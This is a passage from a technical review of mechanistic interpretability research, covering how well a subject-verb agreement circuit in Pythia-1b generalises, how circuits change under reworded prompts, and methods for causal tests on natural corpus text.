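| Sentences | Example | Pairs | Agreement gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (discovery template) | The guard near the doctors | 192 | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 192 | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
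| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 192 | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 32 | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The budget of the film | 80 | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The share kept is at least 0.86 for necessity and 0.94 for sufficiency, and the circuit scores higher on subject relative clauses than on the sentences used to find it. If the circuit depended on prepositions, the tests on both kinds of relative clause should have shown it.

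The lowest scores come from the shortest sentences, where the model favors the right verb most strongly. After ablation, about a third of the gap of 6.49 remains, which still makes the right verb roughly eight times as probable as the wrong one. On the discovery template, the remaining gap makes it only about twice as probable. Pythia-1b evidently has another way of getting agreement right when the verb directly follows the subject. In that case the model predicts the verb from the subject itself, so no head has to move the number information from an earlier token. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, similarly found that GPT-2 used two mechanisms for agreement, one of them only when subject and verb were adjacent.

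The head could score well on each template separately even if it carried number along one direction after a preposition and along another after a relative clause. To test this, the researchers patched activations from one template into another, using sentences with different words and the opposite number. Activations from relative clauses gave 97% and 95% sufficiency on the prepositional template, higher than the 84% for activations from other prepositional sentences. Activations from prepositional sentences gave 78% on subject relative clauses and 72% on object relative clauses. The representation of number is therefore largely interchangeable between these structures, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the separate scores.

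Sentences without a distractor are again the exception. Activations from the other templates work well in them, with sufficiencies of 85% to 93%, but their own activations reach only 53% to 59% in the other templates, barely enough to flip the average prediction.

### New words, added words and the adverb

The remaining template tests start from the prepositional sentences and change one thing at a time. The researchers measured only sufficiency for these.

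| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| 13 new subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new verb pairs | The guard near the doctors (runs/run) | 85% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the distractor | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives before the distractor | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
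| Opening comment | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase of place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The new verbs are a useful test of the last eight neurons because the researchers had chosen those neurons using only forms of "be" and "have". The model's preference between singular and plural forms is weaker for verbs like "runs", with a gap of 2.19, but the circuit controls it just as well.

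The phrases of place make it possible to tell whether a head tracks the subject or the first noun, which the original template cannot do. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", and it stays singular when "guard" becomes "guards". A head that tracked first nouns would encode the same grammatical number in both sentences of a pair, so patching it would have no effect. The 85% score is therefore good evidence that the circuit tracks the subject.

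Adding "often" or "never" before the verb roughly halves the score. Patching then shrinks the gap from 3.70 to 0.56 but doesn't reverse it, so on average the model still slightly prefers the verb that fits the original subject. A loss of about half exceeds the 30% limit in Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*, a proposed standard published online. Every other change in the two tables stays within that limit.

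Pythia-1b still gets agreement right on these sentences, but this circuit no longer explains most of how it does so. The model's gap is slightly larger with the adverb than without it. Finlayson and colleagues saw a similar increase in GPT-2 when they put adverbs between subject and verb, and they suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons near the output may work only when the model predicts a verb straight after a noun phrase, but this may not be the full explanation. When the researchers patch head 13.7, later neurons outside the circuit can still respond to it, and patching the head alone on the discovery template gives a sufficiency of 68%. If the head still carried most of the information about the subject's number to the adverb and different neurons read it there, the score should have stayed near 68%. Part of that information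 probably reaches the adverb by another route, perhaps through another head. Patching each head separately on the adverb sentences would help decide between these explanations.

A similar ambiguity arose in earlier work on other models. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that layers contributed differently to agreement when other words separated the subject from the verb. Its experiments could not establish whether the models had two mechanisms or used the output of one mechanism in two ways.

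### Eighty sentences from Wikipedia

For the corpus test, Yao and colleagues collected 80 sentences from WikiText, half with singular and half with plural subjects, and cut each one off just before the verb. They wrote each sentence's partner by changing the number of the subject, so that "The budget of the film" became "The budgets of the film". Both forms of the subject and of the verb had to be single tokens. If the original verb was in the past tense, they changed it to the present.

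These sentences are a serious test of vocabulary because the nouns used to discover the circuit all name people, while the Wikipedia subjects are mostly things and abstractions, such as "symptoms", "walls" and "influence". Some verbs also come much later than in any template, for example after "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005". A sufficiency of 82% means that exchanging the circuit's activations moves the average gap from 4.29 to about −2.3, which reverses the model's choice of verb.

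The sentence structure is much less varied. All 80 sentences begin with "The" followed immediately by the subject, like the discovery prompts. A preposition comes next in 76 of them, and it is "of" in 62. The verb is "is" or "are" in 74 sentences and "has" or "have" in the other six. Most of the set is therefore the discovery template with new words and longer phrases. Unlike the invented sentence about the guard at the office, these sentences can't show whether the circuit follows subjects or first nouns, because the subject is always the first noun.

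The set also has no sentences with an adverb like "often" just before the verb, the structure on which the circuit failed. It leaves out questions and sentences that open with another phrase before the subject. Yao and colleagues give no rule for how they chose the sentences, so 82% is an average for these 80 sentences, not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. The average could also hide some sentences on which the circuit has little effect, as the average for the IOI circuit did.

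Another problem is that only one sentence in each pair is real, and its partner is invented. The model's preference for the right verb averages 4.29 on the originals and 3.75 on the partners, although the two averages are equal on the templates. Some partners sound odd, such as "The affair of the CWGC", and at least one is grammatically doubtful. The researchers paired "The method and timing of mowing is" with "The methods and timing of mowing are", but many writers would use "are" in both. The difference is modest and can't account for a score of 82%, but it shows that the pairs are only partly natural.

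The researchers could have avoided writing partner sentences by patching in activations from a template sentence with the opposite number, as they did between templates. If this switched the verb's number on Wikipedia sentences, it would also show that the circuit represents number the same way there as on the discovery prompts.

### Where the averages come from

A difference in the ablations also complicates the necessity results. To ablate the circuit on the discovery template, the researchers used average activations from the 400 discovery pairs. For every other kind of sentence, they recomputed the averages on the test sentences themselves.

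Recomputing the averages makes sense because an average from short sentences about guards and doctors may be an unusual value for the model to encounter in a sentence about antimony. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter in an image model tested on larger images than it had seen in training. With recomputed averages, ablating a block reduced accuracy by 0.23 percentage points more than a matched control did, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero with the old averages.

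But recomputing the averages changes the ablation from one level of naturalness to the next, so the necessity scores are not strictly comparable. The number of sentences in each average also changes, from 400 pairs on the discovery template to 80 on WikiText and 32 on the shortest sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. It is unclear whether necessity behaves the same way, but some of the drop from 78% to 73% on WikiText could come from the averages instead of the circuit.

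The averages used for ablation also depend on the balance of singular and plural subjects. One of the ten neurons at the subject has a mean activation of −0.10 on singular nouns and 3.31 on plural ones, so its average over a balanced set is about 1.6. In text where most subjects are singular, the average would be much closer to −0.10. Replacing the neuron's activation with that average would barely affect singular sentences, but would give plural ones an activation typical of singular subjects. Recomputing the averages on unselected Wikipedia text could therefore change the necessity score even if the circuit worked the same way.

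Ablation can also lower a score simply by damaging the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and layers of neurons, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Yao and colleagues did not test whether head 13.7 matters for other tasks.

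These concerns don't apply to sufficiency in the same way, because testing it requires no averages and general damage would be unlikely to make the model switch to the verb that fits the other subject. The sufficiency result of 82% on WikiText, compared with 83% on the discovery template, is therefore the better evidence that the circuit carries over.

### One model and one language

All of these tests use the same trained copy of Pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model from different random starting points, but they did not build or test a complete circuit for any of them. By the end of training, one head in each run contributed more than the others, and its score, the lower of necessity and sufficiency, ranged from 32% to 88% across runs. A circuit built around a single head would probably work well for some of these runs and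 poorly for others. Other models may not use the same circuit for different sentence structures, since GPT-2 small used nearly separate circuits for different agreement templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

The basic design does appear elsewhere. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that one head in Google's Gemma 2B writes the subject's number along a single direction, which a small set of later neurons reads. They found that direction using English sentences. When they added or subtracted it while the model processed Spanish sentences, the verbs changed number. Two other Gemma models had a head with a similar role. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report repeating the Spanish experiment in one of them, where only plural verbs switched completely.

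In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. A given model tended to use the same heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. However, the prompts were less like ordinary text than Yao and colleagues' templates. The researchers asked the model to conjugate a named verb in the present tense, then gave a pronoun, and they kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

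English was an intermediate case because most of its verbs change only in the third-person singular. For that form, the heads involved were more like those for languages with fuller conjugation. Yao and colleagues used this contrast ("The key is" versus "The keys are"), which is one of the English contrasts most likely to resemble agreement in other languages.

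## Reworded prompts that yield different circuits

Yao and colleagues found one circuit and then ran it on new sentences. Researchers can also repeat the search on the new sentences and compare the two circuits. The circuits often look quite different, even when a person would say the task is the same. The model may do the task differently when the wording changes, or the search may have found a different one of several circuits that would all have worked.

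These automated searches treat the model as a network of connections, called *edges*, each running from one attention head or layer of neurons to a later one. A method called ACDC tests the edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with its value on a counterfactual input, and removes the edge if the model's output hardly changes. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, then keep the edges with the highest scores. Both approaches need a cut-off, and small changes in the data can move an edge across it.

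### Overlap and its two reference points

The usual measure of overlap is the *Jaccard index*:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

If two circuits have six edges each and share four of them, they have eight distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard index is J = 4/8 = 0.5. The index is a stricter measure than the fraction of its edges that each circuit shares with the other, which here is two thirds. The overlaps of 92% and 85% that Nainani and colleagues gave for DoubleIO and TripleIO are also Jaccard indices.

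An overlap index of 0.5 is hard to interpret without two reference points. One is the overlap between circuits found in separate searches on the same kind of prompt. Researchers can measure this by splitting their prompts at random into two halves and searching each half separately. If the two halves also give 0.5, there is no sign that rewording changed the circuit.

The other reference point is the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen fraction p of the model's edges, the expected index is about p / (2 − p). This is under 3% for circuits with 5% of the edges, but 18% for circuits with 31% of them, so large circuits can overlap a good deal by chance.

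### Rewording a rating prompt

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives both reference points. It studies models that grade text, for example by rating how grammatical a sentence is from 1 to 5. For two models and three tasks, the researchers repeated their search with the two rewordings described earlier, a light one and a stronger one that also renames the fields.

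In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B rated whether one sentence follows from another. The circuit for a lightly reworded prompt overlapped 74.9% with the original circuit. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped 65–70%, and chance overlap was under 5%. The researchers conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample does.

The other settings are less favorable. The table gives the overlap for circuits built from the 100 top-scoring edges.

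| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Light rewording | Stronger rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |

In four of the six rows, even light rewording yields circuits that overlap with the originals 8 to 18 points less than circuits from two halves of the data overlap with each other. In the other two rows the reworded prompts give more overlap, although the researchers treat the split-half figure as a ceiling. This can happen because the two halves contain different examples, fewer than 100 each, while the reworded prompts use the same examples as the originals. A fairer test would search for circuits using the old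 wording on one half and the new wording on the other.

The stronger rewording lowered the overlap by another 10 to 28 points. The researchers infer that part of the circuit is tied to the field labels. The heads and neuron layers changed less than the edges between them. Even with renamed fields, the overlap in components stayed above 45% in all but one setting.

The choice of search method can matter more than the wording. When the researchers kept the original prompts but calculated the gradients differently, the circuits' edges overlapped by only 41–43% on average. On ten pairs of prompts, the edges that ACDC and the main method found in the same model overlapped by only 2–3%, though this was still several times the chance level.

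### Two groups of agreement templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* draws a much stronger conclusion from overlap. The researchers took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from 15 templates, each with a singular and a plural version, and searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for every prompt. The circuits fell into the two groups described earlier, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and in Pythia-160M.

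Random instability in the search can't easily explain this pattern, because it would have made the circuits vary within each group as well. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, and that an intervention that works on familiar templates may fail on new ones.

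In one example, two prompts yielded circuits with an overlap of 12.6%. The prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "likes". Each circuit had just over 700 edges. The table shows the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
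|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

With the senators circuit, the model preferred the wrong verb for "The teachers the parent". The researchers emphasize this failure, but the reverse swap worked fairly well. A single pair also can't show how often circuits fail to carry over between the two groups.

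The two prompts differ in structure as well as wording. The verb after "The teachers the parent" has to agree with the last word, so the model can predict it from the noun itself. In the other prompt, the model has to carry information about number from "senators" or "like" to "and". The noun that the verb agrees with comes last in six of the 15 templates. Finlayson and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found signs of a separate mechanism for subjects directly followed by their verbs. Some of the difference between circuits may therefore come from what the sentences require. Few people would call these two prompts paraphrases, and GPT-2 small could still use the same circuit for sentences that are paraphrases of each other.

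Near-zero overlap between templates isn't universal either. The researchers studied small models trained on code, some with most of their weights fixed at zero during training. They hoped these sparse models would have to reuse one circuit for every template. In the ordinary models, circuits for different templates overlapped by 37–42% on average, compared with less than 3% expected by chance. In the sparse models, the overlap ranged from 21% to 45%, depending on the task and the type of sparsity. Sparsity didn't merge the circuits, but even without it they overlapped much more than the circuits for the two groups in GPT-2 small.

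### Different edges, same copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. They varied how common the words were but not how the prompt was phrased, so their experiment belongs at the level of new words in the same template.

The model had to copy a word from a list of random words. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. In each of five Pythia models, the researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, on fresh data each time, which produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

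In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5% and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. The gap was statistically reliable and between 1 and 3 percentage points in every model. Word frequency therefore affected which edges the search chose, but most of the variation appeared even when frequency stayed the same.

#### What counts as leaving a circuit intact

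Researchers can leave a circuit intact in two ways. Suppose the circuit includes the edge from head X to head Y, but not the edge from X to head Z. In an *edge-level* evaluation, Y receives X's normal output, while Z receives the output X would have on a counterfactual input. In a *source-level* evaluation, both receive X's normal output because X is the source of at least one selected edge, which restores the edge to Z even though the search rejected it.

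In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% when evaluated at edge level but about 97% at source level. Source-level evaluation could make almost any two circuits look interchangeable, because it fills in whatever either of them lacks.

#### The transfer test

A transfer test then has four steps:

1. Find a circuit on prompts from one condition, such as rare words.
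2. Run it at edge level on new prompts from that condition and record its accuracy.
3. Run the same circuit, without changing any edges, on prompts from another condition.
4. Compare the two accuracies.

If a circuit found on one condition does about as well on a second, the second condition doesn't need the edges that only its own circuit contains. In the four larger models, circuits scored 88–96% on the condition where the researchers found them, and only two or three points lower on the others.

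Transfer was weaker in one direction than this average. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, but it also means the smaller circuits left out something that mattered for rare words.

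In a finer version of the test, the researchers also started with the core of edges common to all five conditions, added edges labeled as specific to one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that condition and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Adding random edges instead barely raised accuracy.

This result is hard to interpret. The rise is as large as the gap between the core and the complete circuit, but in a separate analysis in the paper, edges specific to one condition accounted for a negligible part of that gap. The added edges may have included some that several conditions share, which should help in every condition. The simpler test, which used complete circuits, is better evidence.

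Patching gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the activations at the last word with those from a prompt in another band, models with at least 160 million parameters predicted the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. But the patch worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result therefore shows that the models store the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it is weaker evidence of how they found it.

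Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement, using subjects of different frequencies. The circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. Only one of the five models had a statistically reliable advantage on the band where the researchers found its circuit, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

The experiment shows that different edges are not enough to establish a different mechanism, but not that the two template groups in GPT-2 small share a mechanism. Those groups' circuits had almost no overlap, compared with 37–76% between frequency bands, and changing a sentence's structure may change the model's task in a way that changing the frequency of its words doesn't.

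### Looking for what survives

Other researchers have used rewording to help find circuits. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They noticed that a search on that prompt could fail, while a search on a variant of it found a small circuit that worked on the original.

Wu and Barez exploit this by producing nine variants of a prompt, searching for a circuit on each of the ten versions, running all ten circuits on the original, and keeping the best one. For multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, a language model wrote the paraphrases. They score each circuit from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the full model, penalizing overshooting and undershooting equally. With 1.3% of the edges in a small Llama model, the best circuits scored 0.6 on average. Circuits found using only the original question needed about half of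 all edges to match that score.

Running a paraphrase's circuit on the original question tests transfer in one direction. The high scores show that such circuits can carry over, but not how often they do, because the method keeps only the best of ten. Choosing a circuit by its score on the original question also makes that score higher than it would be on a new question.

Wu and Barez then asked what the different circuits had in common. For one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, they compared 500-edge circuits from the ten versions with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. The variants here were other IOI prompts chosen at random, not rewordings of the same sentence. All the circuits shared 66 edges. If each search had picked edges at random from the model's 32,491, one would expect no edge to appear in every circuit, so the overlap is clearly not due to chance. Another 23 edges were in every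 circuit except the one found on the original prompt, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them.

The edges that appear in every circuit may not be enough to do the task. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. If the model has several workable routes and each search finds only some of them, keeping only the edges that every search finds discards parts that the task needs, while a majority rule keeps more of them. Bootstrapped edge selection similarly keeps edges that score consistently when researchers resample the data.

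Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, build agreement across paraphrases into how they score a model's components. For each example, they compute how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and average the results over several paraphrases. They stack these averages for many examples, separately for the attention heads and the neurons in each layer, then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation. A head scores highly if it contributes strongly to those directions and if the averages for its layer point in a consistent direction across examples.

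The method needs no counterfactual inputs, which are hard to write for free text. Across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it matched or beat gradient-based patching methods. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the top-ten rankings contained only heads from the known circuit.

But averaging assumes that the paraphrases share a mechanism. If a model used one set of heads for half the paraphrases and another set for the rest, the average would blend the two, and you couldn't tell from the ranking. Wu and Barez also averaged edge scores over a prompt and its variants, but the resulting circuits were no better than those from the prompt alone. The two methods differ in many ways, though. For example, Zhang and colleagues rank whole heads and weight matrices instead of edges.

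### Separating a changed mechanism from a noisy search

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two searches may find different circuits. The search may be unstable, so that a new sample of the same prompts gives different edges. Several small circuits may reproduce the behavior equally well, so the wording can influence which one the search finds. Or the model may really contain several independent routes to the answer.

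Repeating the search with the same wording measures its instability. The agreement study in GPT-2 small passes this check because its circuits agreed within each group of templates. But a stable difference between wordings could still appear without the model switching mechanisms. If two circuits work equally well and one template always favors the first, the overlap will look the same as if the model had switched.

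Transfer tests can separate these cases if researchers run them at edge level and in both directions. They should also compare circuits of similar size, since a larger circuit can succeed simply by containing more of the model. For GPT-2 small, this would mean running circuits from each group of templates on many prompts from the other group. Patching activations between templates, as Yao and colleagues did in Pythia-1b, also helps because it tests whether the model represents information in the same form across templates.

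A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or give a memorized answer. In six of the models, ablating attention heads impaired the copying but spared the memorized answers, and ablating neurons did the reverse, so these models used different parts for the two rules.

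The researchers then ran their usual search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, compared with 14% expected by chance. With each answer scored against a single alternative, a circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule but only 58% on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect a changed mechanism, at least in small models built to have two clearly separate ones. Mechanisms in a large language model may share many parts, which would make a change harder to detect.

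Transfer tests can also miss differences between circuits, because ACDC, as used here, keeps or removes an edge at every word position at once. If two wordings use the same edge at different positions, a circuit found on one will still work on the other, even though the model relies on different words. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that the same head in the IOI circuit can carry different signals in different templates, so high overlap can also be misleading.

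The full design also takes a lot of compute. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours with three searches per condition, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five per condition for models with a billion or more parameters.

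## Causal tests on ordinary corpus text

When researchers reword a template, they still control both sentences in each pair. Sentences from newspapers, reviews and websites don't come in pairs, so to run causal tests on them, researchers have to edit the text, align sentences with different structures, or do without a counterfactual input.

### Why corpus text resists patching

Patching needs closely matched inputs. Rai and colleagues, for example, change only the cue that decides the answer and keep the number of tokens the same. Two real sentences almost never match this closely. The RAVEL benchmark uses Wikipedia sentences as sources of patched values, but topic, length and grammar generally change along with the property of interest. Yao and colleagues wrote matching partners for their 80 WikiText sentences, but doing this for thousands would be slow.

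The choice of counterfactual sentence also affects the result. In the "greater-than" task, a model reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. Researchers usually take the counterfactual activations from the same sentence with "01" in place of "41". Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found that the heads that matter for the original sentence in GPT-2 small also matter for the "01" version, which makes sense because the model still has to rule out "00". When they used "00" instead, the heads that compare numbers became less important. A contrast with "01" can therefore hide heads that a contrast with "00" reveals. Researchers can choose a suitable contrast once for a template, but in a corpus they have to choose one for every sentence.

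Token positions also don't line up across sentences. Position 4 may hold a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next, so an average over that position means little.

Most measures of success also require one right answer and one wrong one. After "She left the meeting and went", a model could reasonably predict "home", "back", "to" or "straight". KL divergence doesn't require a right answer, but it counts every change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to the mechanism under study.

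Finally, several mechanisms usually contribute to the same prediction. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway led from his name to "basketball", while another started from the word "sport" and promoted sports in general. Both prompts in a matched pair would contain "sport", so the second pathway's effect would cancel out, but ordinary corpus text has no matched prompt to cancel it.

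### Editing real sentences

One solution is to make the missing partner automatically. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that changes the number or gender of a noun in a real Spanish sentence and adjusts the words that must agree with it. The program uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. It makes a separate copy of the sentence for each noun it changes.

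For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The article and adjective change with the noun, but the second "el" stays because it belongs to "código". The program changes gender only for nouns that refer to people or animals, since a word like "puente" (bridge) has only one gender.

The rest of the sentence stays the same, even if the result is odd. For example, "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") becomes a sentence about a man who gave birth. This is deliberate, because feminine and masculine nouns tend to occur with different verbs and topics in real text, and the edit separates gender from these associations.

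Amini and colleagues ran the program on two treebanks, which are collections of real sentences annotated for grammar. A native speaker checked 100 of the edits and judged 73 correct. That accuracy is good enough for averages over thousands of sentences, but any single pair is unreliable.

The researchers then fed both versions of each sentence to a model and measured the average difference between its activations for the noun:

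average effect = mean of (activation in masculine version − activation in feminine version)

For comparison, they also calculated an unpaired difference by subtracting the average over all real feminine sentences from the average over all real masculine ones. In BERT, the paired differences from the two treebanks pointed in very similar directions, but the unpaired ones agreed less. The unpaired difference evidently partly reflected the topics of each treebank.

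The researchers also estimated the effect from 2,740 pairs of template sentences and got a quite different direction from the one they had found in real text. An intervention based on the template estimate could therefore miss much of gender's effect in ordinary sentences. But the mismatch may be partly due to the unusual way these templates were made. Amini and colleagues had taken English sentences about professions, added "handsome" or "pretty" before nouns to force the right gender, and then machine-translated them.

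To test whether the average difference applied to individual sentences, the researchers hid a noun from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and recorded the words it predicted in that position. They compared the predictions for the original and edited sentences, then added the average difference to the activation from the original. This closed about 59% of the gap between the two sets of predictions for gender and 56% for number. The unpaired average closed 54% for gender and 59% for number, so building pairs carefully made little difference here.

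Adding edited sentences to the test set made much more difference to probes. A probe that read the noun's gender from a summary of the whole sentence was right more than 90% of the time on real sentences, but its accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above guessing, when the researchers added the edited ones. The probe had apparently relied on context that usually goes with a gender. Testing only on corpus text would have missed this, because new corpus sentences contain the same context.

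Edited sentences can provide evidence that a grammatical property, rather than the words that tend to accompany it, changes a model's activations on real text. Amini and colleagues did not look for the heads or neurons responsible, but others could do so by using the edited sentences as counterfactual inputs for patching, as long as the edited words keep the same number of tokens. The approach only works for properties that a program can change by rule, and nobody has a comparable rule for turning a sarcastic sentence into a sincere one.

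### Aligning sentences of different lengths

Pairing a sentence with an edited version of itself helps researchers study one sentence at a time. To find a circuit, they also have to combine results across sentences in which the same position holds different kinds of word. Most automated searches avoid this problem by ignoring position, as ACDC did on the copying task.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that adding up an edge's scores across positions can distort the ranking of edges in two ways. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can cancel out. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured both problems on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while using the same scoring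 on different samples changed 3.9%. The figures for the second problem were almost the same.

Their solution is a *schema*, which divides every sentence in a dataset into spans with the same roles. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "war" has the role of subject. In another sentence, "Black Plague" can fill the same role even though it is longer. The search then has four steps:

1. Score each edge at each position in the actual sentence.
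2. Add up the scores of that edge between each pair of spans.
3. Average these sums over all sentences, and use them to choose a circuit whose positions are spans instead of tokens.
4. For each test sentence, translate the spans back into tokens and ablate everything outside the circuit.

Writing a schema takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it. Claude proposed three schemas from different samples of the data, merged them, and labelled every sentence. The researchers accepted a run if at least 90% of the sentences had their spans in the right order and every token in exactly one span.

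In one version, the researchers also marked the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. For the greater-than task, the marks led Claude to separate the first two digits of the first year from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. This separation matters because the model only has to compare the last two digits.

The researchers tested each circuit by measuring how often it predicted the same next token as the full model, which would also work on text with no single right answer. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and the WinoBias test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it.

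Circuits that distinguished positions matched the model well at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges on the greater-than task. Part of this difference is by construction, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every token. Circuits based on the schemas written with the help of the marks were about as faithful as those based on human-designed schemas, and slightly more faithful for IOI in Llama-3-8B. That exception may be because people had designed their IOI schema around what they knew of GPT-2 small.

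However, the WinoBias, IOI and greater-than prompts all came from templates, 33 of them for WinoBias, rather than from corpus text. Schemas handle varying length, but the experiments don't show how well they handle varying structure. A schema requires the same spans in the same order, so "At the office, the guard" and "The guard at the office" would need separate schemas. The pipeline also discards up to 10% of sentences because the labels don't fit, and in real text such sentences would often be the ones most worth testing.

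Choosing a counterfactual also remains a problem. Several would have been reasonable for WinoBias, and each would have favoured different components, so Haklay and colleagues used mean ablation there instead. A schema can therefore support a claim about where a mechanism works across sentences that share an outline, but not about a corpus as a whole.

### Finding a circuit without counterfactual inputs

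In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using natural text without partner sentences. The task was to classify the sentiment of texts in NusaX, a dataset with the same texts in Indonesian and ten local languages.

They adapted a method called contextual decomposition for transformers, from *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). It splits the activation of each head into an average and whatever is left over:

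activation on this text = average activation + deviation

The method then follows both parts through the network to estimate how much the deviation contributes to later heads and to the output. On templates, researchers can take the average over counterfactual sentences, such as IOI prompts with other names, but natural text has no obvious equivalent to these sentences.

Nur'aini and colleagues replaced it with an average over ordinary texts, using equal numbers from each sentiment class. The balance matters because an unbalanced average is skewed toward the more common class. For example, if a head's activation is +1 on positive texts and −1 on negative ones, and 80% of the texts are positive, the average is 0.6. That average already contains most of the signal for "positive", so the head deviates by only 0.4 on a positive text but by −1.6 on a negative one. In a balanced set, the average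 is 0 and the deviations are equal in size.

They also changed how the method ranks heads. The original score compares the size of the deviation's contribution with that of the average, so a head that pushes strongly towards the wrong answer can rank highly. The new score takes direction into account:

relevance = contribution to the right label − average contribution to the other labels

For a head that acts through later parts of the model, the score measures how far its contribution points in the direction that separates the right label from the others. The search starts at the output, selects the heads with the highest scores, and works backwards from them. After pruning, about 63 of the model's 512 heads remained.

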